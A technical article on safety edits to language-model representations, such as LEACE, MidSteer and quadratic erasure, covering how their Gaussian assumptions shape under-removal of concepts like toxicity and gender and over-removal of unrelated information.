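# How assumptions about the shape of embeddings decide what a safety edit removes

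## What a safety edit is fitted to, and the two ways it can fail

A safety edit changes a neural network's internal vectors, or the weights that produce them, to remove a harmful or protected concept such as toxicity, unsafe content or a person's gender. Developers can apply one without retraining the model, and they can usually compute it from a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples. Most edits use only the average vector of each class and the covariance, which measures how the vectors spread around the average. These statistics describe a class completely if its vectors form a single Gaussian cloud. Otherwise they describe it only partly, and the edit can fail by leaving the concept in place or by damaging something else.

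### From prompts to clouds of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, which the model's layers revise one after another. A token's vector at a given layer is the model's representation of that token; researchers also call it an embedding or an activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the residual stream as the usual place to intervene. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits vectors of 768 to 5,376 numbers, depending on the model.

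A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. If we run a thousand toxic comments through a model and keep one vector from each, we get a cloud of a thousand points. Neutral comments give a second cloud. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) built their two clouds from online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. They kept the vector of each comment's last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole comment.

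The linear representation hypothesis is the usual justification for expecting that moving a point in this space will change what a model writes. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, so adding the direction strengthens the concept, and the projection onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues count this among the field's unproven working assumptions. They distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which only some do. An edit needs only the weak version, provided its target is one of the concepts that do.

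Write h for a representation, and give the toxic class the subscript 1 and the neutral class the subscript 0. The mean and covariance of the toxic cloud are

μ₁ = E[h | toxic]

Σ₁ = E[(h − μ₁)(h − μ₁)ᵀ | toxic]

where E stands for the average. The mean is the centre of the cloud. The covariance is a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. It fixes the width of the cloud in every direction, since the variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣ₁u.

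A Gaussian is the bell curve extended to d dimensions. Its density at h is proportional to

exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

so it has one peak, elliptical contours and very thin tails. The formula contains nothing except μ and Σ, so anyone who knows those two knows the whole distribution. No such thing holds in general. A coin that pays +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, exactly like the standard bell curve, and the two look nothing alike.

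### Three forms of edit

The simplest edit adds the same vector to every representation it touches:

h′ = h + αv, with v = μ₀ − μ₁

Here v is the difference in means, pointed from toxic to neutral, and α sets the strength. At α = 1, the edit moves the centre of the toxic cloud onto the centre of the neutral one without changing the cloud's shape. Practitioners call this steering when they do it while the model runs. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, this shift is exactly the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement. The edit needs only the two means, but it may also use them to choose which vectors to move. When Singh and colleagues steered a model away from toxicity, they moved a vector only if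 it was closer to the toxic mean than to the neutral one. A badly estimated mean would then distort both the shift and the choice of what to shift.

Projection deletes a direction instead of moving along it. For a single direction w,

h′ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

after which every vector, toxic or neutral, has a zero component along w. With several directions, P stands for the projection onto the subspace they span. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses the form h′ = h − βPh while the model runs, with β between 0 and 1 setting how much of the component to take away. The same operation works on weights. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, replace a weight matrix W by (I − P)W, so that the edited layers can no longer write into the toxic subspace.

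A safety edit requires estimating which directions to remove and choosing how many. Duan and colleagues start from 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and look for the directions along which the paired differences vary most, so their edit depends on second moments as well as means. These directions can also carry harmless content. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) describes an earlier method of the same family, which leaves a mean direction in place to avoid disturbing how the model uses frequent non-toxic tokens.

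The third form is the general affine map, h′ = Wh + b, which can stretch and rotate a cloud as well as move it. Singh and colleagues choose W and b so that the toxic cloud matches the neutral one in mean and covariance, which requires the mean and covariance of each cloud. *LEACE* (2023), a widely used eraser, is also affine. It guarantees that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess.

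In d = 4,096 dimensions, a mean has 4,096 entries and a covariance has about 8.4 million distinct ones. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, fitted their steering vectors on 800 pairs of examples. They note that even for a mean, the standard guarantees for robust estimates on Gaussian-like data require many more examples than dimensions. The shortage is worse for a covariance. An estimate from 800 vectors of length 4,096 has exactly zero variance in at least 3,297 independent directions, whatever the true distribution.

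### Under-removal

An edit under-removes a concept when the concept is still recoverable or active afterwards, for all inputs or for some subgroup. Being recoverable and being active are different properties, and each has its own test.

To test recoverability, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the representation. They have to train a new probe on the edited vectors, because one trained on the original vectors may rely on the signal that the edit removed, and its failure would prove little. Leakage is the new probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. If 60% of the test examples are neutral and the probe gets 75% right, the leakage is 15 percentage points. Avitan and colleagues use a small neural network with 128 hidden units as their probe, so that it can detect curved boundaries as well as flat ones. For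 each language-model setting, they train on 7,200 examples and test on 2,400 others.

Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much information is present. A flexible probe may score well by exploiting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control task in which the same probe is trained on random labels to see how well it does. A weak probe may score badly even when the information is present. Zero leakage therefore means only that this kind of probe did not recover the concept, and Avitan and colleagues say that their figures do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

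Leakage is also an average, so it can be low even when a small subgroup remains easy to recognise, which matters a good deal for clustered data. Suppose half the examples are toxic, and an edit makes 95% of the toxic ones indistinguishable from neutral text but leaves the other 5% perfectly recognisable. The best probe then reaches 52.5% accuracy, a leakage of 2.5 points. Avitan and colleagues count an edit as having reached chance if leakage is within half a point of zero, so an edit could pass that test while leaving 1% of the toxic examples perfectly recognisable.

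A model's output shows whether a concept is still active. To measure toxicity, Singh and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, scored them with an automatic classifier, and averaged each prompt's worst score across all prompts. A probe cannot replace this test because, as they point out, a model whose representations no longer separate toxic from neutral text may lose the ability to tell the two apart and could produce toxic text more often. Erasing the distinction is the goal for gender in a hiring classifier, but it is probably the wrong goal for toxicity, where the edit should push representations to the neutral side.

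### Over-removal

Over-removal is damage to information or behaviour other than the target concept. The most direct way to measure it is to test a control concept, which the edit should leave unchanged. Avitan and colleagues paired gender with profession and safety with helpfulness. They trained one probe for the control concept on the original vectors and another on the edited ones, then recorded the drop in accuracy. Some pairs of concepts are much harder to separate than others. In their celebrity photographs, the correlation between the attribute "male" and wearing lipstick has an absolute value of about 0.80, so an edit that removes the first can hardly avoid affecting the second.

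For models that generate text, the most common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. Researchers compute either the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text or a larger model's perplexity on the edited model's output. Broader evaluations also include general benchmarks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. It compared the edited models with the unedited ones on fluency, language understanding, factual knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, jailbreak resistance, refusals, social bias and truthfulness.

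Their steering added concepts instead of removing them, but it did the same kind of damage. On the smaller model, difference-in-means steering raised expression of the target concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26 on scales of the same length. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the gain stayed at 0.31 while the losses grew to 0.61 and 0.58. Checking only the target concept would have suggested that the edit transferred fully to these languages.

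All these measures share a blind spot: they register damage only to what somebody thought to test.

### Why both numbers belong together

If an edit maps every representation to the zero vector, no probe can recover toxicity, gender or anything else. Singh and colleagues use this example to explain why erasure methods are designed to find the smallest change that removes the target concept. It also shows that leakage alone is not enough to judge an edit. Damage alone is not enough either, because an edit that changes nothing would get a perfect score.

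Real edits fall in between, and they usually improve one score while worsening the other. In Singh and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, matching the means lowered average worst-case toxicity from 0.39 to 0.33 but raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. Matching the covariances as well lowered toxicity to 0.29 and raised perplexity to 30.7. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across most adjustable methods, with stronger steering causing larger side effects.

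However, an edit that does more damage does not necessarily remove more. Duan and colleagues cut the toxicity score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.452 to 0.253 by projecting out their toxic subspace, while perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. When they instead projected out a random subspace of the same dimension, perplexity rose to 13.8 and toxicity barely changed, at 0.462. An edit aimed in the wrong direction can thus fail in both ways at once, which is a concern when the estimates behind it are poor.

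Part of the trade-off between removing a concept and preserving everything else would remain even with perfect estimates. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much information about the original vector the edited vector can keep once it contains none about the concept. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a bound of the form γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L, where ε is the erasure error, γ is the damage to neighbouring concepts, κ is the degree to which the target is entangled with them, and L is a constant. If there is any entanglement, ε and γ cannot both be zero. Some over-removal is therefore unavoidable for an entangled concept, and only the excess is due to the method or its assumptions.

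A fair comparison holds one failure fixed and measures the other. Avitan and colleagues limit the loss of control accuracy to, say, one or three points, and report the lowest leakage each method reaches within that limit. They also report coverage, the number of settings in which a method stays within the limit, because a method that exceeds it in the hard settings will look excellent on the rest. When the control attributes were those most correlated with the target, a rival eraser called Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit for only 2 of 40 facial attributes, compared with 19 for their own best variant, so its near-zero average leakage covers only the easy attributes.

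### Three departures from a single Gaussian

Vectors are heavy-tailed when they have extreme values far more often than a Gaussian with the same variance would. For example, across 500 toxic prompts, one coordinate might be close to 1 for 499 of them and equal to 500 for the last. That last prompt doubles the mean and raises the variance from almost nothing to about 500, even though it is a genuine toxic prompt.

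A class is multimodal when it has several separate regions of high density. Abdullaev and colleagues clustered the last-token vectors of harmful instructions and found that they fall into coherent groups. Suppose neutral text sits at (0, 0), insults at (3, 0) and threats, equally common, at (0, 3). The toxic mean is (1.5, 1.5), where there is no toxic text. Subtracting this mean from every toxic vector moves insults to (1.5, −1.5) and threats to (−1.5, 1.5). The toxic and neutral means are now the same, but both toxic groups are still well apart from neutral text.

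Contamination means that a fraction of the fitting data does not come from the distribution to be estimated. Anderson and colleagues study contamination by random text, by examples with swapped labels, and by examples of some other behaviour inserted by an attacker. If one pair in five has its labels swapped at random, the difference in means on average keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of the length it would have with correct labels.

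In the first example, a shift computed from the inflated mean would move 499 ordinary prompts too far along a coordinate that may have nothing to do with toxicity. In the other two, the concept survives the edit. But these are toy cases with one or two coordinates, and real vectors can depart from the Gaussian in all three ways at once. It remains to be seen which departure causes which failure in practice, and how large the failure is.

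## Edits computed from means and covariances

Among the standard edits, a shift matches the means of two classes, and an affine map can match both their means and their covariances, for embeddings with almost any distribution. The Gaussian assumption comes in only when someone concludes that two classes with the same mean, or the same mean and covariance, are indistinguishable.

### The difference-in-means shift

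Suppose we want to move the toxic cloud so that its mean lands on the neutral mean, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Let t(h) be the displacement of the vector h. The average displacement has to be μ₀ − μ₁, and for any rule of displacement

E‖t(h)‖² = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + (total variance of t(h))

The variance of the displacements is zero only if every vector moves by the same amount in the same direction. A constant shift is therefore the smallest edit that matches the means, whatever the shape of the cloud. Singh and colleagues prove a version of this for affine edits that change one class and leave the other alone, assuming only that the means and covariances are finite.

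Shifting the toxic distribution to match the neutral mean reproduces the neutral distribution only if the neutral distribution is a shifted copy of the toxic one. In that case, the shift is the optimal transport map. Two Gaussians with equal covariances meet this condition. Abdullaev and colleagues describe this case, and *One Vector or Many?* (2026), a study of steering in models stored at reduced numerical precision, also relies on it. Two identical crescents or two identical sets of five clusters would also meet the condition. The Gaussian assumption is convenient because it lets us check the condition by comparing covariances.

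There is also an argument for the shift that makes no use of transport. Labels are often slightly off: annotators may have marked rudeness when the model keeps track of hostility. EleutherAI, a research organisation that publishes open language models, considers this case in a blog post on difference-in-means editing. Suppose the model reads its own concept with an unknown linear predictor βᵀh + c, which does at least a little better than a constant guess on the annotators' labels. Then β must have a positive inner product with

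δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Let δ be the mean embedding of toxic examples minus the mean embedding of neutral ones. If a linear predictor of toxicity beats every constant predictor under the usual convex losses, its output must increase along δ. Otherwise its average output would be no higher for toxic examples than for neutral ones, and it could not beat a constant. (A loss is convex if the average loss over several predictions is always at least the loss of their average.) Subtracting δ therefore lowers the output of every such predictor, while subtracting a vector in any other direction raises the output of at least one. This result does not require Gaussian data. However, it covers only linear predictors, and it justifies the direction of the shift without limiting how much information about toxicity remains afterwards.

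### When the two clouds have different spreads

N(2, 9) denotes a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 9. If the toxic class is N(2, 1), the neutral class is N(0, 1), and the two are equally common, the best possible classifier puts a threshold at 1 and gets 84% of examples right. If we subtract 2 from every toxic value, both classes become N(0, 1), and no classifier can do better than 50%.

Now let the toxic class be N(2, 9) instead. The best classifier starts at about 78%. The same shift turns the toxic class into N(0, 9), which has the same mean as the neutral class but three times its standard deviation. A classifier can now call a value toxic if it lies far from zero on either side. It should put its boundaries where the two densities cross:

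(1/3) exp(−x²/18) = exp(−x²/2)

This gives x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. About 88% of neutral values fall inside these boundaries and about 60% of toxic values fall outside, so the classifier is right 74% of the time. The shift removed all of the classifier's advantage over chance in the first case, but only four of 28 percentage points in the second.

The optimal transport map between two Gaussians with different covariances also stretches and squeezes:

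T(h) = μ₀ + A(h − μ₁)

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

Here Σ₁^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ₁ when multiplied by itself. A is the only positive definite matrix for which AΣ₁A = Σ₀, so it reshapes the toxic ellipsoid into the neutral one. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map reduces to the shift. In one dimension, A is the neutral standard deviation divided by the toxic one, and the map from N(2, 9) to N(0, 1) is T(x) = (x − 2)/3. This map sends a toxic value of 8 to 2, and both values are two standard deviations above their class means. The shift alone would move 8 to 6, where there is practically no neutral text.

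The average squared movement under this map is

‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀ − 2 tr (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the example this comes to 4 + (3 − 1)² = 8, compared with 4 for the shift. Getting rid of the last 24 points of leakage doubles the average squared movement, and it probably also raises the risk of damaging something else.

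T gives any distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ the mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, whether or not the distribution is Gaussian. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, rely on a classical inequality to show that T does this with the smallest possible mean squared displacement. By this inequality, moving one distribution onto another requires at least as much mean squared displacement as moving between Gaussians with the same means and covariances, and the two amounts are equal only if T carries the first distribution onto the second. Singh and colleagues derive the same formula by least squares, also assuming finite moments and invertible covariances but no particular shape. The Gaussian assumption lets us conclude that T matches the whole distribution, not just its mean and covariance. Without it, we would need some other reason to believe that one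 distribution is an affine copy of the other.

*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) follows a cloud of 4,000 vectors, reduced to 16 dimensions, as it moves between layers of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. At the model's exit, the Gaussian map, an affine map computed from means and covariances, explained 39% of the movement. The remaining 61% was more than noise, since it agreed closely with an exact transport calculation on the individual points (a rank correlation of 0.83). The 39% does not carry over to safety edits, because it describes movement between layers rather than from toxic to neutral text. Still, two clouds from a real model can evidently differ a good deal in ways that their means and covariances don't capture.

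A shortage of examples for estimating covariances also affects the Gaussian map. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses this map to stop vision-language models from describing objects that are not in the picture. A finite calibration set can give noisy or nearly singular covariance estimates, so the paper fits the map only inside a small subspace and blends each estimate with a multiple of the identity.

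### LEACE, step by step

Both edits described so far change only the toxic vectors, so using them requires knowing which vectors are toxic, and labels aren't available while a model is generating text. *LEACE* avoids this problem by applying the same affine map to every vector, regardless of class.

Its guarantee, called linear guardedness, is that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower loss than the best constant guess. For convex losses, this holds whenever the classes have equal means. By convexity, the average loss of a predictor βᵀx + c on a class is at least the loss of its average output on that class, βᵀμ + c, where μ is the class mean. If the means are equal, this output is the same for both classes, so always guessing it does at least as well as the predictor. The converse holds for common losses such as cross-entropy, so if the means differ at all, some linear predictor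 has a lower loss than the best constant guess. The means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label, because the covariances are p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of toxic examples and δ is the difference between the class means.

Among all the affine maps that make the class means equal, LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. It works in four steps:

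1. Centre. Subtract m, the mean of all the vectors, toxic and neutral together.
2. Whiten. Multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of all the vectors together. The cloud now has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.
3. Project. In the whitened space, the class means differ by Wδ. Delete each vector's component along that direction.
4. Unwhiten. Multiply by the inverse of W and add m back.

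If u is the unit vector along Wδ, the steps combine into

h′ = m + W⁻¹(I − uuᵀ)W(h − m)

For two classes this simplifies. W⁻¹u is a multiple of δ, and uᵀW is a multiple of δᵀΣ⁻¹, so

h′ = h − δ aᵀ(h − m), with a = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The vector a is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ and scaled so that aᵀδ = 1. The number aᵀ(h − m) measures how toxic the representation looks, and the edit subtracts δ times this number. After the edit, the class means differ by δ − δ(aᵀδ), which is zero. If Σ has no inverse, as happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions, the edit uses a pseudo-inverse instead.

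An ordinary projection, which deletes the component along δ, would also make the means equal, but whitening first does less damage. An example similar to one in the appendix to LEACE shows why. Let h₂, the second coordinate, measure a harmless property such as formality, and let h₁ = h₂ + e, where e carries the toxicity signal. Suppose h₂ and e are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and the class means differ only in the first coordinate. The ordinary projection deletes that coordinate, and the average squared change is 2. For LEACE, a is (1, −1) when the means are one unit apart, so the edit subtracts h₁ − h₂ = e (apart from its mean) from the first coordinate. That coordinate becomes a second copy of formality, up to a constant, and the average squared change is 1. Both edits remove all linear information about the concept, but the average squared change is half as large with LEACE because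 it uses the correlation between the coordinates.

### From "no linear predictor" to "no predictor"

LEACE requires only that the second moments (the averages of squares and products of coordinates) are finite, but it guarantees only that linear predictors fail. To guarantee that all predictors fail, we need to know something about the shapes of the classes.

If the toxic class is a copy of the neutral class shifted by δ, LEACE makes the two identical, because it sends h and h + δ to the same point. Even the most flexible classifier then cannot tell them apart. The standard case is Gaussian classes with equal covariances, but as with the plain shift, the classes can have any shape, as long as both have the same one. When the true means and covariance are known, LEACE still works if both classes have the same heavy tails or clusters, but fails if these differ between the classes.

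When toxic and neutral text have different covariances, a classifier can sometimes still tell them apart after LEACE. Take two independent coordinates. Let neutral text be N(0, 1) in both, and let toxic text be N(2, 1) in the first and N(0, 9) in the second. LEACE sets the first coordinate to 1 for every example and leaves the second unchanged, so a classifier that uses the second coordinate is still right 74% of the time. If the unequal variance lies along a instead, LEACE removes that difference too, because it removes all variation in aᵀh. With only one coordinate, as in the earlier example, LEACE would set every value to the overall mean, which removes all information about toxicity and everything else.

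Even the guarantee about linear predictors is limited to convex losses, which exclude accuracy. The distributions N(0, 9) and N(0, 1) from earlier have equal means, but a linear classifier with a single threshold at 1.57 gets about 62% right. A logistic regression trained on enough data would not find this threshold, because a constant guess already minimises its cross-entropy loss. A linear probe at chance therefore does not prove that every linear threshold is at chance.

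This may help explain an experiment on gender by Singh and colleagues. They edited representations of short web biographies, then trained logistic regressions to predict which of 28 professions each person had. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men and women, and they took the root mean square of these gaps. Since the edit that matches covariances applies to one gender only, they used a small neural network to guess each person's gender, with 96.8% accuracy. On Meta's Llama 2 7B, the gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after matching the means, 0.133 after LEACE and 0.085 after matching covariances as well. Accuracy on professions barely changed, from 0.786 to 0.783. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from matching the covariances, even though the classifier was linear. Two possible reasons are that the spread differed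 on either side of a threshold, and that equal means for men and women overall do not guarantee equal means within a profession such as surgery.

In GPT-2, by contrast, LEACE alone cut the gap from 0.168 to 0.093, and matching covariances reduced it only a little further, to 0.070. When Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on dialect, using tweets in African-American and Standard American English, the two kinds of matching reduced bias by about the same amount. How much of a concept lies in the covariances seems to vary with the model and the concept, so it probably has to be measured in each case.

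They also checked whether biographies of the same gender still sit close together after an edit. The average squared distance between two random vectors depends only on their means and covariances, so matching both across genders makes this average the same within a gender as between genders, whatever the distributions. They acknowledge that this result doesn't cover small neighbourhoods, so they tested those directly. After the edit, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is the rate expected by chance because 52% of the biographies were of men.

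### Projection, switching and MidSteer

Many developers skip the whitening and just project out δ. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, and is the least-squares optimal eraser if the representations have mean zero and identity covariance. By the two-class formula, the two methods also agree if δ lies along a principal axis of the cloud and the overall mean has no component along δ. We have no particular reason to expect raw activations to meet either condition. When they meet neither, plain projection still equalises the means, but it moves the vectors further than necessary.

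MidSteer also deals with switching, which replaces one concept with another instead of deleting it. The obvious way is to subtract twice as much:

h′ = h − 2δ aᵀ(h − m)

This reflects the cloud, which flips the sign of its covariance with the label. Gaintseva and colleagues call the edit LEACE-Switch and prove that it is the smallest affine change with this effect. But a reflection works in both directions. They tested the edit on SDXL, an image generator, by switching violence to peace. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how closely each image matched each concept. For prompts about peace, the images' average match to peace fell from 54.9 to 48.7, while their average match to violence rose from 50.0 to 53.6. This is a serious side effect for a safety edit, because people who asked for peaceful pictures got more violent ones.

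The MidSteer edit avoids the symmetry by using two labels, one for the source concept and one for the target. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the representation with these two labels. Gaintseva and colleagues look for the smallest affine change after which the covariance with the source label equals c₂. For a single pair of concepts, the solution is

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁) a₁ᵀ(h − m), with a₁ = Σ⁻¹c₁ / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

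The edit reduces to LEACE when c₂ = 0 and to LEACE-Switch when c₂ = −c₁. In the test on SDXL, prompts about peace kept their low match to violence (50.3) and matched peace slightly better than before (57.1). The derivation again uses only second moments, so it guarantees only that the edit transfers a covariance. Edited toxic text may still differ from helpful text in other ways.

On language models, MidSteer limited the damage to unrelated concepts more reliably than it reduced toxicity. Gaintseva and colleagues switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat and rated how well the model could still write about four unrelated concepts, on a scale from 0 to 10. At the highest strength they tried, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the rating for unrelated concepts almost unchanged at 8.48. Plain steering at the same nominal strength left toxicity at 0.380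 and cut that rating to 3.11. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, however, MidSteer lowered toxicity only from 0.265 to 0.256 at that strength, and weaker settings raised it as high as 0.284. Plain steering lowered it to 0.239, although the helpfulness score fell from 0.081 to 0.031. The four unrelated concepts again scored much higher under MidSteer.

All of these edits also need the covariance Σ, which does not depend on the concept, so developers can estimate it once per model and reuse it. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples to estimate it. When they varied the number of prompts on Llama 2 7B, results changed little beyond about 5,000, which is still about five times the 1,000 prompts they used for each concept.

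### Quadratic erasure

LEACE equalises means, but the 74% classifier still works because it uses variances. Quirke and Belrose developed an edit called QLEACE (quadratic LEACE) that equalises the variances too. They designed it to test whether neural networks can still learn to classify images once the simple statistical differences between the classes are removed, so their experiments are about learning, not safety.

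Quirke and Belrose first extend the theorem behind LEACE to polynomial predictors. A polynomial predictor of degree N can use products of up to N coordinates, so a quadratic predictor (N = 2) can use squares, which let it express the rule "far from zero on either side". They prove that if the classes agree in all their moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant guess under a convex loss. The proof follows the one for linear predictors, but with more terms, because a polynomial's average output on a class depends only on that class's moments up to order N. They also prove the converse for cross-entropy and similar losses. To keep every quadratic predictor from beating a constant guess under these losses, an edit must therefore give all classes the same mean and covariance.

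The theorem leaves open which mean and covariance the classes should share. QLEACE chooses the pair that minimises the average squared movement. This turns out to be the mean and covariance of the Gaussian barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to the Gaussians that represent the classes. If class i has weight λᵢ, mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, the barycentre's mean is the weighted average of the μᵢ, and its covariance S solves

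S = Σᵢ λᵢ (S^(1/2) Σᵢ S^(1/2))^(1/2)

where the first Σᵢ on the right is a sum over the classes. There is no closed-form solution in general, so Quirke and Belrose find S by repeated approximation. Each class then moves to the barycentre by the Gaussian transport formula, with S in place of Σ₀.

In one dimension, the barycentre's standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations. If the toxic class is N(2, 9), the neutral class is N(0, 1), and the two are equally common, the barycentre is N(1, 4). Moving both classes to the barycentre shrinks the toxic class's standard deviation by a third and doubles the neutral class's. The average squared movement over all examples is 2, compared with 4 if only the toxic class is moved to match the neutral one. After either edit, the two classes have the same distribution, so the best classifier is 50% accurate.

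QLEACE needs only finite second moments and invertible covariances, and its choice of target is optimal for classes of any shape. If the classes are Gaussian, it also makes their distributions identical, because a Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance. Matching these two matches every higher moment as well, so no polynomial of any degree can distinguish the classes. Classes with other distributions can still differ in their third and higher moments, and nonlinear erasers try to remove these differences.

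### Backfiring

QLEACE gives each class its own map, so it has to know the class of every example it edits and, unlike LEACE, can leak that class into the edited data. Suppose every pixel in an image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the edit adds 0.3 to images of ships and subtracts 0.3 from images of trucks. The means may agree, but the digits after the decimal point reveal every label. In Quirke and Belrose's geometric description of the general case, pixel values fill a box, and each class's map slants and stretches the box differently. A sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognise which box an image came from. They call it backfiring when a network trained on the edited data outperforms one trained on the original data.

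EleutherAI had already found the problem with a simpler edit. If the label z is known (1 for toxic, 0 for neutral), the smallest change that makes the means equal is h′ = h + (p − z)δ. With balanced classes, this moves each class halfway towards the other. It changes the data less than LEACE does, but in preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it computes h′ from h alone. The same holds for steering edits that use a classifier's prediction of the class from h, since that prediction also depends only on h.

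Quirke and Belrose measured how hard the edited images were to learn from by training networks on increasing amounts of data and adding up the validation loss along the way. This total, called the prequential description length, is high if a network learns slowly. The averages below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with normalised pixel values. MLP is a plain feedforward network, LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the last two are modern image classifiers.

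| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

As the theory suggests, QLEACE made learning harder for the plain feedforward network than any other edit did. For ConvNeXt V2, however, it made the images far easier to classify than the originals. It also eventually helped Swin V2, although the total over training does not show this. Both modern networks learned very slowly from the edited images at first, but after about 16 passes through the data, the loss dropped sharply and finished below the level for unedited images. The effect does not require a large or sophisticated network. On CIFARNet, another set of photographs, QLEACE made learning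 easier for every MLP with two or three layers.

Quirke and Belrose tried two ways around the problem. One, a gradient-based method, adjusts the training images directly until their class means and covariances nearly agree, with a penalty for departing from the originals. It did not backfire, but it produces only a finished set of images and no map that can be applied to new data, so it can't be used for a model that has to process new prompts.

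The label-free variant, ALF-QLEACE, is closer to what a safety edit would need. It applies LEACE, then finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average class covariance. It projects that direction out of every example, recalculates the covariances and repeats. Because every example goes through the same map, the edit cannot add information about the label. But it leaves some of the quadratic information in place, and each further projection deletes a whole direction, including anything else stored there. In the two-coordinate example, it would have to delete the second coordinate entirely to remove the difference in variance.

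With ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2, images edited with ALF-QLEACE were slightly easier to learn from than images edited with LEACE alone, although ALF-QLEACE had removed more. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions of highest variance partly normalises the data and so helps training, but a test with normalised pixels was inconclusive. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE reliable for making a concept harder to learn.

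Backfiring matters more for a safety edit when something is trained on the edited vectors. EleutherAI suspects that erasure with known labels is most useful inside a frozen, already trained model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. A nonlinear probe trained after such an edit can adapt to those traces, so it could show more leakage than before the edit, even if the model can no longer use the concept.

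## What remains after means and covariances are matched

In real language models, a small neural network can usually still recover a concept after an edit equalises the class means. Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts in each of 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, giving 39 settings. After LEACE, which equalises the means, leakage averaged 18.6 percentage points. It fell to 8.9 points when they also deleted the two directions in which the class covariances differed most, and to about zero with their full method, MANCE++, which takes many small steps guided by a nonlinear probe.

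The concepts were sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender in short biographies, and the safety of a model's answers. All vectors came from the middle layer of each model. The table below gives each method's mean leakage when it may lower accuracy on the control concept by at most three points. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction the classifier uses. IGBP trains a nonlinear probe and moves vectors towards the probe's decision boundary. MANCE+ runs LEACE before MANCE, and MANCE++ runs both LEACE and the two-direction projection first.

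| Method | Mean leakage (points) | Settings within the limit | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 of 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 of 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 of 39 | 4 |
| LEACE and two-direction projection | 8.9 | 38 of 39 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 of 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 of 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.0 | 39 of 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 of 39 | 32 |

With a stricter limit of one point, MANCE++ left 1.6 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 33 settings. LEACE left 18.3 points in 38 settings.

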